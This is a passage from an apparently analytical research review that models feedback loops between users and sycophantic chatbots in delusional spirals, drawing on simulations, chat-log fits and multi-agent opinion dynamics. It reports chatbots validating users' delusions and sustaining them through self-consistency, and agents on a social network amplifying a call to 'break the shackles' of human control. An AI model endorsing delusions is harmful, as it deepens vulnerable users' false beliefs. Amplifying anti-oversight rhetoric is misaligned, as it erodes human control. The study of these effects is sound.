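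The average score rose by about 0.02 per turn for simulated users from the delusion-related forums, with all three chatbots. It fell by slightly more than 0.01 per turn for the comparison group. In one example, a simulated user began by imagining a different life, then described a café it felt destined to run, and later spoke of returning to the café. GPT-5 told it that this "truly sounds like memory rather than fantasy". The user's score rose unevenly from 0.42 to 0.90. Models with a single fixed claim leave out this kind of escalation, in which the story itself changes.

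The researchers then added the DelusionScore of the user's latest message to the chatbot's prompt and told the chatbot to respond accordingly. The scores now fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. In the café example, the chatbot suggested that a repeated thought can come to feel like a memory, and the user's score ended at 0.21. If a chatbot becomes more cautious as the score rises, it supplies negative feedback. But the new prompt also contained the words "delusion score", which could make a chatbot cautious whatever the number was. A comparison with a constant or random score would show whether tracking the user's score made the difference.

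Shimgekar and colleagues fitted a slope to the score over the conversation, which shows whether the language changed. They did not estimate the coupling, meaning how much each party affected the other. Changing the prompt showed that the chatbot's behaviour affects the simulated user's language, but not that a loop caused the original rise.

Another explanation is that each simulated user gradually settled into the style of the posts it was imitating. The café user started at 0.42 and ended near the score of a typical post from a delusion-related forum. An example user from the comparison group started at 0.45 and dropped to around 0.05 within nine turns, near the score of a typical post about physics or cooking. Such a drift would also explain why the slopes were so similar for three very different chatbots, since the same model played the user in every case. The researchers could test this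 by having the simulated user reply to a fixed series of bland messages.

The evidence for the rise is also weaker than the main results suggest. The researchers matched users by activity and writing to make the two groups comparable. Without matching, the slope for the delusion-related group was −0.001 with GPT-5, 0.004 with Qwen and 0.014 with Llama. It is unclear why this group's slope depends so much on matching, because all 1,166 users from the delusion-related forums stayed in the analysis and matching should mainly affect the comparison group.

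### A language model in the user's role

A simulated user can provide a fair test of the chatbot's half of the loop. A chatbot responds to text, so if a simulated user writes what a distressed person might write, such a person could get the same reply. Simulation also lets researchers study dangerous conversations without putting anyone at risk. The test is fair only if the chatbot behaves as it would with the public, and GPT-4o-mini did not do so when it was playing a character.

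The user's half is harder to simulate. When GPT-5-nano, playing the user, writes that a café feels real, it is following an instruction to continue a conversation in somebody's style, and agreeing with the last message may be the easiest way to do so. Researchers can score the conviction it expresses but have no private conviction to compare it with, whereas a person may type "I'm sure" and still have doubts. A simulated user also has no friends to consult and does not stop replying because the conversation has become dull or frightening.

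These simulations are therefore experiments on two language models in conversation. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that self-reinforcing dynamics between the models may have influenced their results. If so, the results could be accurate for pairs of models but overstate or understate what happens to people.

### Can these results give a loop gain?

Calculating a loop gain requires the output of one experiment to be the input of the other, but the available measurements do not fit together this way. Dubois and colleagues measured how sycophancy scores change with wording, but nobody knows how much the two chatbots that Cheng and colleagues used differ on those scores, or how many points on a seven-point scale separate a person who writes "I believe" from one who writes "I am convinced".

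In the live chat, switching the chatbot from criticism to endorsement raised people's ratings by 1.04 points. Suppose this effect fades before the next conversation, and the user and chatbot each respond roughly in proportion to the other. By a rough calculation, the loop then runs away, with a gain above 1, only if a 1.04-point rise in the user's rating is enough to switch the chatbot from criticism to endorsement. The chatbot would have to be very responsive, and the small difference between "believe" and "am convinced" doesn't suggest that it is, although that result comes from other topics and single messages.

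The large difference between questions and statements could also mean that the chatbot's response rises sharply when a user moves from asking about an idea to asserting it, but barely changes after that. This would be early saturation, as in the tanh equations. The loop could then turn a curious user into a moderately convinced one without taking them much further. But the form of a sentence is a poor guide to conviction, and Brooks kept asking questions when he was already deeply involved.

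An average gain below 1 would also not rule out delusional spirals. Most chatbot users do not develop them, so the average user presumably has a low gain, and the experiments recruited mostly ordinary users. People at risk may respond to validation several times as strongly as ordinary users do. A study would have to estimate each person's gain, which requires measuring the same person many times.

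None of these experiments followed the same people over many turns and measured how the user and chatbot influenced each other. The number-puzzle experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* recorded confidence every round, but it lasted only three rounds. Longer experiments are feasible, since Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included a three-week study with a representative American sample in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. But that study examined how people approach their closest relationships, not how sure they become of a claim. Chat logs cover much longer conversations, and Augustin and colleagues describe a study of logs in which a chatbot's endorsement of delusions was associated with continued use. However, logs contain only what users chose to type.

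In the missing experiment, researchers would privately ask participants how sure they were after each reply, and separately score their messages for expressed conviction. In some turns, they would randomize the amount of validation to measure how much it changes the person's conviction. In others, they would let the chatbot respond freely to measure how closely its validation follows what the person has written. They would question participants again after a break to measure how quickly the effect fades, since the models require that rate as much as the two responses. Because researchers could not ethically try to talk participants into a delusion, the claims would have to be harmless, and people may give those up more easily than a discovery they think will change the world.

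## Fitting the loop to real chat logs

Some chat logs follow a delusion from start to finish, but researchers cannot vary anything in them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* fits a model of the loop to the logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them, and estimates how strongly each party's messages influenced what came next.

### The logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection, which has some 390,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by AI. Others answered a survey or came through journalists. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. Nine of the logs include new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine include discussions of whether the AI is sentient. One participant tried to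 found a church, and another died by suicide.

The researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, look for them in every message. It found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. But the definition is broad enough to include both telling users that their ideas have grand significance and summarising what they said to show understanding, which need not validate anything. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary users, so we can't tell from this figure whether these chatbots were unusually sycophantic. The users endorsed a delusion in only 15.5% of their messages.

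Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages could be a result of heavy use as well as a cause of it.

### Four pathways

The model in *The Dynamics of Delusion* labels every message "yes" or "no". A message is a "yes" if it endorses something impossible or extremely implausible, apparently in earnest rather than as a joke or part of a story. Each "yes" can make later ones more likely along four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user to their own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own.

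Each pathway has a running total of past delusional messages, which fades with every turn taken by the party under influence:

new total = *r* × (old total + new delusional messages)

Here *r* is the share of influence that survives one turn. The totals then determine how likely the user's next message is to be delusional:

log-odds = user's baseline + (strength × total from chatbot) + (strength × total from user)

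The chatbot has a matching equation. The influences add up in log-odds (a logistic link), so adding 1.26 raises the chance of a delusional message from 5% to 16%, or from 50% to 78%. In the model, participants differ in their baselines and in how strongly each pathway affects them, but the rates of fading are the same for everyone. All totals reset to zero when a new conversation begins.

To test whether the chatbot influences the user, the researchers refitted the model without that pathway. The fit became much worse, with a chi-square statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom, where anything above 7.8 is significant at the usual 5% level. The three degrees of freedom correspond to the pathway's average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and how fast the influence fades.

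The statistic is this large partly because there are so many messages. By this report's calculation, the improvement makes each observed label only about 0.7% more probable on average across roughly 217,000 user messages. The result is very unlikely to be noise, but the chatbot's earlier messages do little to help predict a typical user message. They may help much more in stretches of conversation where delusions occur.

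### How strong the influences are and how long they last

The table gives the estimates for an average participant. A half-life is the number of turns the influenced party takes before half of the influence has faded. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, in log-odds.

| Pathway | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Push on the next message | Total push on all later messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
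| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 1.62 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 3.95 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.02 |

In the model, influence fades once before it has any effect, so only 22% of this pathway's strength of 5.68 is left when the chatbot replies. That is still enough to multiply the odds of a delusional reply by 3.5. A delusional reply then multiplies the odds of a delusional next message from the user by 1.7.

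The chatbot's influence on users lasts longer than their influence on it, as the paper says, but it still fades within a few messages. One delusional reply pushes the user's next message by 0.53, the one after that by 0.23 and the third by 0.10. A user who stays deluded for weeks cannot be responding directly to a single reply. Either new delusional replies keep arriving or the user's own messages sustain the delusion.

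### Why the chatbot's own words matter most

Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's earlier messages pushed its later ones towards delusion by 1.09 in log-odds. The average was 0.39 for the user's influence on their own messages, 0.38 for the chatbot's influence on the user, and 0.24 for the user's influence on the chatbot.

The chatbot's earlier replies influence it more than the user's messages do because their effect fades slowly enough to accumulate. Suppose a chatbot has a 5% baseline chance of a delusional reply. If the user endorses a delusion in every message, the combined effect adds 1.62 to the log-odds of a delusional reply, which raises the chance to 21%. If the chatbot has endorsed the delusion in every earlier reply, the combined effect adds 3.95, which raises the chance to 73% even if the user has changed the subject. Real users also endorsed delusions in only 15.5% of their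 messages, so their short-lived influence should average about 0.25, close to the 0.24 in the paper.

The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after it is pushed. They call this pathway self-consistency maintenance and suggest that it comes from training a model to produce likely text, since a reply that contradicts the previous one is usually unlikely. If they are right, a chatbot that flatters less could still sustain a delusion it had already endorsed.

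However, researchers cannot use the logs alone to distinguish self-consistency from a conversation that stays on one topic. A chatbot helping to write a long manifesto about a delusion will produce one delusional message after another, whether or not its own earlier messages affect it. To test whether they do, researchers have to change those messages and keep the rest of the conversation the same.

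Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 language models a question such as whether chess is a sport, with either "yes" or "no" already filled in as the model's own answer, and then asked a different question about chess. Changing only that word changed the second answer. Armstrong also traced most of the effect to a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect and, in most models, did little damage to general performance, so developers may be able to weaken this kind of self-influence.

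The effect is less uniform in longer conversations. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations about tasks such as coding and mathematics, replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write the last reply again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then examined 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 64% of these, replacing a single earlier reply improved the result, although most individual replacements changed nothing. A few replies may therefore cause most of the harm, whereas the model fitted to the chat logs gives every delusional reply in a given log the same strength.

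In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), planting errors in a model's history made the model more likely to make further mistakes. The effect was stronger in larger models, at least among those that did not reason before answering.

These experiments concern quizzes and routine tasks. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original conversations in *DelusionEval* by replaying excerpts from 18 of the participants' chats to newer models. Each model saw the real conversation up to a user message, with the original chatbot's replies presented as its own, and wrote the next reply. In the excerpts chosen because the original chatbot had endorsed a delusion, 85% of its replies did so. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on these excerpts, it endorsed a delusion in 37% of its replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 1.2%. A history full of delusional replies evidently does not make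 every model continue in the same way.

The figures exaggerate the improvement, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and even the same chatbot would probably do better on a second try. Longer histories also made GPT-5.4 worse. Another 100 earlier messages raised its rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, after allowing for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. (This broader category includes claims to be sentient.)

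### What self-influence does to the threshold

The two-variable model, in which a user's conviction *u* and a chatbot's support *b* feed each other, left self-influence out. It can be added with one term for each party:

*u*′ = −*u* + tanh(*s*₁*u* + *g*₁*b*)

*b*′ = −*b* + tanh(*s*₂*b* + *g*₂*u*)

The user's conviction now supports itself with strength *s*₁, and the chatbot's support does so with strength *s*₂. The rest of this subsection is this report's own calculation. Near neutrality, self-influence offsets part of the fading, so *u* fades at rate 1 − *s*₁ instead of 1, and *b* at rate 1 − *s*₂. As long as both strengths are below 1, a small lean grows if:

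*g*₁*g*₂ > (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)

Without self-influence, the threshold is a loop gain of 1, as before. If the chatbot's self-influence is 0.6 and the user has none, the threshold falls to 0.4. If both have a self-influence of 0.6, it falls to 0.16.

If a user and a chatbot each have a gain of 0.7, the loop gain is 0.49. Without self-influence, any enthusiasm the user brings to the conversation dies out. With *s*₂ at 0.6, the same pair moves away from neutrality and the user settles at 65% confidence, even though the chatbot is no more responsive to the user and the user is no more open to flattery.

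Self-influence in the chatbot does not raise the user's maximum conviction, which is 80% for a user with a gain of 0.7. But once *s*₂ exceeds 1, the chatbot's support can sustain itself without encouragement from the user, so the chatbot does not return to neutral when the user begins to doubt.

The values of *s*₁ and *s*₂ cannot be taken directly from the table of pathways, because its figures are shifts in the log-odds of a yes-or-no label, while *s*₁ and *s*₂ act on a continuous level of conviction or support.

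### From four pathways to a loop gain

The main text of *The Dynamics of Delusion* gives no overall loop gain, so it does not show whether these conversations were above the threshold. The product of the two strengths that link user and chatbot means little, because it omits fading and self-influence and is in log-odds, while the loop runs on messages. Its value of 7.1 is therefore not good evidence of an explosive loop.

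The gain is the number of further delusional messages that each delusional message produces. A shift in log-odds changes a probability *p* by roughly *p* × (1 − *p*) times the size of the shift. If a chatbot endorses delusions in 5% of its replies, one more such reply leads directly to about 0.19 further ones through self-influence. If it endorses them in 50% of its replies, one more leads directly to 0.99.

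This report's rough calculation combines all four pathways for an average participant, assuming that the user and chatbot take turns and endorse delusions equally often. When fewer than about 30% of messages are delusional, an extra burst of delusional messages dies out. Between about 30% and 70%, the burst grows. Above about 70%, it also dies out, because there is little room for more. Without the chatbot's influence on the user, the burst would always die out, though very slowly at 50%.

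On these numbers, a stray delusional remark in an ordinary conversation has no lasting effect, but a conversation already full of such remarks can sustain them. The chatbot's self-influence brings the conversation close to the threshold, and its effect on the user raises it above the threshold. This conclusion is fragile, because if the self-influence were slightly weaker, even the full loop would stay below the threshold or would grow only in a much narrower range.

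A proper estimate would need each participant's own baselines and strengths, because a gain calculated from averages may not fit any of them. It would also need to carry the uncertainty in every estimate through to the final number and handle breaks between conversations better. The model resets all influence to zero after each conversation, and half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. The reset may be reasonable for a chatbot without memory, but not for users, who still remember a discovery when they open a new chat. One participant pasted a message into one conversation after another to restore the chatbot's personality, so the chatbot's side of the loop also continued across breaks.

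### Would it have happened anyway?

A simpler explanation for these 19 cases is that the users might have become deluded whatever the chatbot wrote, and that it supplied only the subject and some of the words. People have long built new technology into their delusions. A 1919 psychiatric study described patients who thought that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Some people believe that television presenters are talking to them, but nobody concludes from this that television causes psychosis. Psychiatrists know that contradicting an established delusion seldom cures it, so a more sceptical chatbot might not have helped. A chatbot's response could matter more, however, while an idea is still forming.

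The test with the removed pathway counts against the strictest version of this account, in which a chatbot's messages don't help predict what the user will write next once the user's own earlier messages are taken into account. The economist Clive Granger proposed this kind of test in 1969. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past improves a forecast that already uses the other's past. This is weaker than ordinary causation. A falling barometer improves a forecast of tomorrow's weather but doesn't cause that weather.

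A chatbot's reply could predict a user's next message without influencing it, as a barometer predicts a storm. Suppose a user at the start of a manic episode writes, "It's all connected, isn't it?" The message might be labeled "no" for delusional content because it is ambiguous. The chatbot, which has read the whole conversation, spells out the connection between the user's theory and the fate of the universe, and that reply is labeled "yes". If the user's next message is openly delusional, the fitted model will attribute the change to the chatbot's reply, although the user may have had the idea all along. This can happen because yes-or-no labels discard most of the information in a user's message, and the chatbot's reply recovers some of it.

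Errors in the labels make this problem worse. About a third of the user messages that the language model labelled delusional were not delusional according to most of the human raters. The raters also often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 for users' messages and 0.60 for chatbots'. The labelling model's input also included the three messages before the one being labelled. A delusional reply from the chatbot could therefore have made the model more likely to label the user's next message delusional, creating a false link between the two.

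Even a perfectly accurate label for a message would not measure how certain the user is. "I may have found something impossible" and "I have proved it beyond doubt" could both count as a "yes", so a user could grow more certain without any change in the data. The model therefore tracks how often people express delusions, while most models of the loop predict how sure those people are.

The choice of participants also limits the result. They had all reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Such a sample can show what a spiral looks like, but not how often spirals happen or whether the same pathways are weaker in people who never spiral. It may over-represent cases in which the chatbot seemed to play a large part, since those are the cases people blame on a chatbot.

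More reports from the same support group partly support both accounts. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of them in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. Among the 95 people who described their own experience, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, which suggests that many were vulnerable before the harm began, though only 8% mentioned a psychotic disorder. But the dated cases clustered between April and September 2025, starting around the time OpenAI released its unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and there is no obvious reason why psychotic episodes unrelated to chatbots would cluster then. The cluster may also reflect growing chatbot use and the timing of the survey, which opened in August 2025, when people were likely to report recent events. The researchers draw no conclusion about cause, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a clinical paper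 on the same phenomenon, also states that nobody has yet established a causal relationship.

Both accounts can also be partly true. A manic episode might start a delusion that a chatbot then prolongs, or makes so elaborate that the person acts on it. Developers would benefit from knowing how much less deluded these users would have become with a different chatbot. *DelusionEval* shows that newer models reply differently to the same messages, but nobody knows what the users would have written back.

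Existing logs might still provide a better test. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation could have produced a more or a less delusional reply. Researchers could have the original chatbot answer each message many times to measure how delusional its replies usually were at that point. If users became more delusional after a reply that happened to be worse than usual, their own state of mind could not explain the difference, because the reply was worse only by chance. Recreating the original chatbot is difficult, however, because a rerun of GPT-4o lacks the hidden instructions and the memory of earlier chats that may have shaped its replies to these users.

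## Putting a second model in the user's place

Developers already let language models debate, review each other's work and coordinate with no person present. In the equations of the loop, two sycophantic models first converge on a middle position, and only the opinion that remains at that point can grow. Sycophancy in both models therefore does not guarantee that they will talk each other into something absurd.

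### The argument for a runaway pair

In *The Dynamics of Delusion* and most other models of the loop, the user's equation has much the same form as the chatbot's, so a second chatbot can take the user's place in the equations. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, describes what might happen when chatbots interact this way. One agent published a call to "break the shackles" of human control, and others praised the post and turned it into a call to action. The paper calls this pattern a sycophancy loop and argues that agreement is the easier continuation in a closed system, because contradicting a peer requires words to which a model assigns low probability in that context.

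Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite a similar explanation for why two copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into "spiritual bliss": each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm, and the increases compound. People may amplify each other in this way too. Chandra and colleagues mention co-rumination, in which adolescent friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and both become more anxious and depressed.

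Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Each model's expressed support for a claim rises with the other's.
2. Near neutrality, each responds more than one for one, so a little support comes back as more.
3. Nothing outside the conversation corrects them.
4. Therefore they drive each other to an extreme.

### Agreement first, escalation afterwards

The two-variable model can test this reasoning. Let *x* and *y* be the two models' support for a claim, from −1 (sure that it is false) to 1 (sure that it is true), and give both the same gain *g*:

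*x*′ = −*x* + tanh(*gy*)

*y*′ = −*y* + tanh(*gx*)

All numbers in this section that have no source are this report's own calculations from the equations.

When both opinions are near neutral, their average grows at rate *g* − 1 and their difference shrinks at rate *g* + 1. A higher *g*, meaning more sycophancy, speeds up both changes, but the difference always shrinks faster than the average grows.

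With a gain of 1.5, two models that start at 0.3 and −0.3 both end at neutral because they have no shared tilt to amplify, even though they are as sycophantic as the argument requires. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1 instead, both end at 0.86, which corresponds to 93% confidence. The more convinced model first falls from 0.3 to about 0.17, then starts to rise. About nine tenths of the disagreement disappears within one unit of time (how long unsupported conviction takes to fade to 37% of its starting value), but the pair needs more than seven units to climb to 0.8, so early on the models would look as if they had compromised.

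Two models told to argue opposite sides equally hard are poor candidates for a runaway. In the equations, they balance at neutral, and any small imbalance determines which way they move from there. If they start at 0.30 and −0.28, their shared tilt is only 0.01, and it takes nearly five time units to reach 0.1.

When the gains differ, the less responsive model's starting opinion has more influence on the outcome. If one model has a gain of 1 and the other a gain of 2.25, the loop gain is the same as before, but the first model's starting opinion counts one and a half times as much as the second's. If the first starts at −0.25 and the second at 0.3, both end up against the claim, although the model in favour started with the stronger opinion.

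### When the models take turns

These equations let both models adjust continuously, but in a conversation they take turns. Suppose each reply depends only on the last message, so that a message of strength *m* receives a reply of strength tanh(*gm*). The conversation then always ends on the first speaker's side. If the model at −0.1 speaks first, the replies run −0.15, −0.22, −0.32 and so on toward −0.86. The other model's 0.3 has no effect, because that model's first message is already a reply.

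If both models write at the same moment, each answering the other's previous message, they never agree. Each adopts the position the other has just left, so they keep swapping sides. This is an artefact of the models having no memory, but it shows that the timing of messages, which is easy to overlook when setting up an experiment, can determine whether the models agree.

Adding memory partly restores the earlier result. If each model keeps half of its own previous opinion and takes the other half from its response, the pair at 0.3 and −0.1 ends in favour of the claim even if the model at −0.1 opens. Speaking first is still an advantage, because the opening model's starting opinion counts more than twice as much as the other's. If the opening model starts at −0.2 instead of −0.1, both end up against the claim. Some memory is the more realistic assumption, because chatbots normally read the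 whole conversation, including their own messages. An experimenter should still have each model open half of the conversations.

### Moving towards the other, or past it

"Sycophancy" can mean accommodation, which is moving towards the other party's opinion, or amplification, which is going beyond it, and the argument does not distinguish between them. If a user says "this is probably right", the reply "yes, probably" is accommodation and "this is certainly right" is amplification. Repeated accommodation averages the two opinions, so it cannot move either party past the more extreme starting opinion.

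With a gain of 1.5, the model amplifies a message at 0.3 into a reply at 0.42. A message at 0.9 gets a reply at only 0.87 because the response saturates. The same model can therefore strengthen a mild belief and slightly moderate an extreme one.

The starting opinions determine whether an experiment can distinguish averaging from amplification. The table compares a pair that averages with equal weights with one that amplifies with a gain of 1.5.

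| Starting opinions | Averaging pair ends at | Amplifying pair ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.86 |

The most informative design for detecting amplification starts both models on the same side and checks whether either goes past the point where the more convinced one began. Starting them on opposite sides is natural for studying persuasion but is the worst design for detecting amplification, though it can work if it runs long enough and records degrees of support. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) found that opposed copies of a model tend to drift into agreement, but it recorded a choice between two options, which cannot show whether the agreement then became more extreme. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that sycophancy makes debating models settle too early on wrong answers,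 which is harmful but can happen through accommodation alone, without amplification.

Ko and Geiping measure how far a conversation partner pulls a model's replies. They compare where the replies end up when the model talks to a copy of itself with where they end up when it talks to a different model. A pull of 0 means the partner made no difference, 1 means the model reached the partner's usual endpoint, and above 1 means it overshot. Most pulls fell between 0 and 1. However, the measure compares the meaning and style of whole replies rather than conviction, so a model could overshoot in confidence without the measure showing it.

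### Do the premises hold?

The safest assumption in the argument is that each model becomes more supportive as the other does. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) presented five leading models with an opposing opinion, and none moved away from it. Reversing one model's response is enough to stop the loop. If one model is sycophantic and the other grows more critical as support rises, the two-variable equations return the pair to neutral at any gain. Two contrarians, however, push each other's opinions apart. Bizyaeva and colleagues prove that agents who compete in this way can form lasting disagreement once they pay enough attention to each other, so telling both models to be critical could leave them confidently holding opposite views.

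It is doubtful that a model responds more than one for one to the other party's opinion, but the argument doesn't need it to. Yang estimated that these models shift their opinion by 0.15 to 0.43 for each unit of change in the other party's. Those low figures don't rule out a runaway, because they leave out how much of its own opinion a model keeps. If each model keeps a share *k* of its distance from neutral and adds a share *c* of the other's, two models with the same tilt multiply it by *k* + *c* at every exchange. With *c* at 0.2, the tilt shrinks if *k* is 0.7, stays the same if *k* is 0.8, and grows by 5% per exchange if *k* is 0.85.

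The middle case is plain averaging. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that averaging models largely fit the opinions of most of the language models it tested, which suggests that real pairs may be close to this boundary. A slope estimated over the whole range of opinions can hide a steeper response near neutrality, and the argument depends on the slope there.

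Even if all three premises hold, they imply only that neutrality is unstable, not that the models end up at "an extreme". Two models with gains of 1.05 satisfy every premise but stop at 69% confidence. To reach 99%, both need gains of about 2.3.

### A lean against the claim

The premise that nothing corrects the models overlooks what they bring with them. Training gives a language model a lean, an opinion on a topic to which it tends to return by itself. To represent a lean against the claim, subtract a constant *h* inside each response:

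*x*′ = −*x* + tanh(*gy* − *h*)

*y*′ = −*y* + tanh(*gx* − *h*)

A model whose partner is neutral now settles at tanh(−*h*), slightly against the claim. At a gain of 1.5 and a lean of 0.1, that is 45% confidence in the claim, close to no opinion. Yet the pair that started at 0.3 and −0.1 now ends up about 95% sure that the claim is false, instead of convinced that it is true. The runaway state in favour still exists, at 90% confidence, but two models that start out equally convinced reach it only if they both start above 0.21.

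A lean of about 0.21 removes that state altogether. To find this critical value, look for the point where the runaway state merges with the unstable one that separates it from disbelief. With both models at *x*, a fixed point satisfies *x* = tanh(*gx* − *h*). The two states merge where the curve on the right has a slope of exactly 1, which happens at *x* = √(1 − 1/*g*). Putting this value back into the equation gives the critical lean:

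*h* = *gx* − artanh(*x*)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. The third column of the table expresses each critical lean as the confidence of a single model with a neutral partner.

| Gain of each model | Critical lean | Confidence in the claim with a neutral partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.06 | 47% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 26% |
| 3 | 1.30 | 7% |

Mild doubt is therefore enough to stop two moderately sycophantic models from talking each other into a claim, however enthusiastically the conversation starts. Very sycophantic models must be nearly sure the claim is false. The exact values depend on where the lean enters the equation. Bizyaeva and colleagues add their bias term outside the saturating function, which lowers the critical value at a gain of 1.5 to about 0.14. If only one model has a lean, and it enters inside tanh as before, that lean has to be about 0.40.

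*Behavior of Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics over Large Networks* uses a single term to represent individual bias or external input. A search result that contradicts the claim would therefore have the same effect in the equation as the model's own bias against it, as long as the model kept receiving that result.

This protection depends on the lean being both correct and strong. If training has left both models with a common misconception, the loop amplifies it, and above the critical value the models cannot reach the truth however enthusiastically they start. Two copies of one model share every such mistake. The lean may also be weak where it is most needed. Yang found that some models pulled a group back to the accepted answer on settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth, but that on debatable claims the group averaged its members' views. A model may have little lean on a theory like Allan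 Brooks's, which nobody had written about before.

The equations also hold the lean constant throughout the conversation. When researchers replayed real delusional chats to GPT-5.4, longer histories made its behaviour worse, so a lean measured in a fresh conversation may overstate the protection it gives after a hundred messages.

### What carries over from the earlier models

The formula for double-counting still applies when a second model replaces the user, with one weight for each model. The assumption that each party's own evidence is independent is harder to justify. Suppose two copies of a model both know the same fact, which adds 1 to the log-odds and justifies 73% confidence. If one copy hears the other's opinion and adds it at full weight, its confidence rises to 88%, even though the other copy was not repeating the first copy's opinion and provided no new evidence.

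The general version of Qiu and colleagues' theorem about mutual trust does not distinguish people from AI systems, so two models also lock in when the product of their trust levels exceeds 1. Below that threshold, the theorem's guarantee that beliefs converge on the truth depends on new measurements, so it does not apply to two models in a closed conversation, where neither takes any.

If each model starts with one measurement, with a typical error of 1, and trusts the other at 0.9, their confidence stops growing once it matches what ten measurements would justify. That level of confidence implies a typical error of 0.32, but they have only two measurements between them, so the actual typical error stays at 0.71 however long they talk. With two models, the threshold determines only whether their confidence has a limit. The pair can learn the truth only if at least one of them has access to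 something outside the conversation.

The Bayesian user of Chandra and colleagues carries over least well to a second model. That user voices opinions in proportion to an accumulated belief, which makes a false belief reinforce itself. A sycophantic model in the user's place might instead support whatever the last message supported. Suppose each model does this with probability π and otherwise reports a random fact, which favours the truth 60% of the time. Then, for any π below 1, 60% of messages favour the truth in the long run, the same as with two impartial models.

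In this version, sycophancy lengthens the runs of messages supporting the falsehood. At π = 0.8, these runs last about eight messages on average, compared with fewer than two for impartial models. A naive listener could become nearly certain of the falsehood during such a run, but would eventually recover. If the models' messages instead follow an accumulated belief, the falsehood becomes self-sustaining again.

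The informed user also has no obvious counterpart when a second model takes the user's place. In Chandra and colleagues' hierarchy, the informed user is at the top and reasons about a chatbot that flatters a naive user, who in turn believes the chatbot is impartial. Two identical models would have to be at the same level while each reasoned about the other from a higher one.

In the log-odds model by Ghosh and colleagues, the gain was already a product of two responses, so putting a second model in the user's place means replacing the user's openness to flattery with that model's. Unequal rates of switching towards and away from the falsehood act as a lean. Their later network model does not include a second sycophantic model either.

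Self-influence may matter more when a second model takes the user's place. For two equal models whose support also sustains itself with strength *s*, a shared tilt grows when *g* + *s* > 1. Self-influence also makes disagreement last longer, because the difference shrinks at rate 1 + *g* − *s*. Two models with a gain of 0.9 and self-influence of 0.6 amplify a shared tilt as fast as the pair with a gain of 1.5, but take about twice as long to settle their differences.

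*The Dynamics of Delusion* fitted equations for the user and the chatbot to chat logs. Replacing the user's equation with a second copy of the chatbot's gives a rough comparison. The chatbot's baseline of −2.57 in log-odds corresponds to delusional content in 7% of messages, and the user's baseline of −2.98 corresponds to 5%. The earlier estimate of the gain left out these baselines. With them included, an average user and chatbot have a single resting level, at which about 6% of the user's messages and 12% of the chatbot's are delusional. Two copies of the chatbot can rest with 15% of their messages delusional, or with 93% if something first pushes them past 35%.

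The difference arises because the second chatbot responds more strongly than the user did, both to its partner and to its own earlier messages. The calculation replaces random yes-or-no messages with their average rate, which leaves out chance runs of messages that could in practice move a pair from one level to the other. It also assumes that a chatbot would respond to another chatbot as it did to distressed people, most of whom were talking to GPT-4o.

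## What language models do to each other's opinions

Experiments on pairs and groups of language models can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. In these experiments, models influence each other, but their opinions usually settle within a few exchanges, often near the models' default leanings.

### Four pulls on an opinion

When two copies of a model end up agreeing, one may have persuaded the other, or both may have drifted back to the opinion training gave them. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) tried to distinguish these effects in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*. They gave each of two agents a short monologue, which a model had written in the voice of someone with a given opinion, and presented it as the agent's own thoughts. The agents then exchanged three-sentence messages for five rounds. After each round,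 the researchers asked both agents to rate a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and kept the question out of the agents' memory. They ran 25 discussions for every combination of starting opinions on 12 topics, from vaccination to pizza and sushi.

The agents did not always adopt their assigned opinions. In one case, Llama 3.1 was instructed to write as a firm opponent of vaccination but produced a disclaimer, and the resulting agent rated the need for vaccination at 1.99 before the discussion began.

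Brockers and colleagues then fitted an equation with four pulls to the agents' changes of opinion:

change = *p* × (partner − own) + *l* × (lean − own) + *a* × (2 − own) + *o* × (opening − own)

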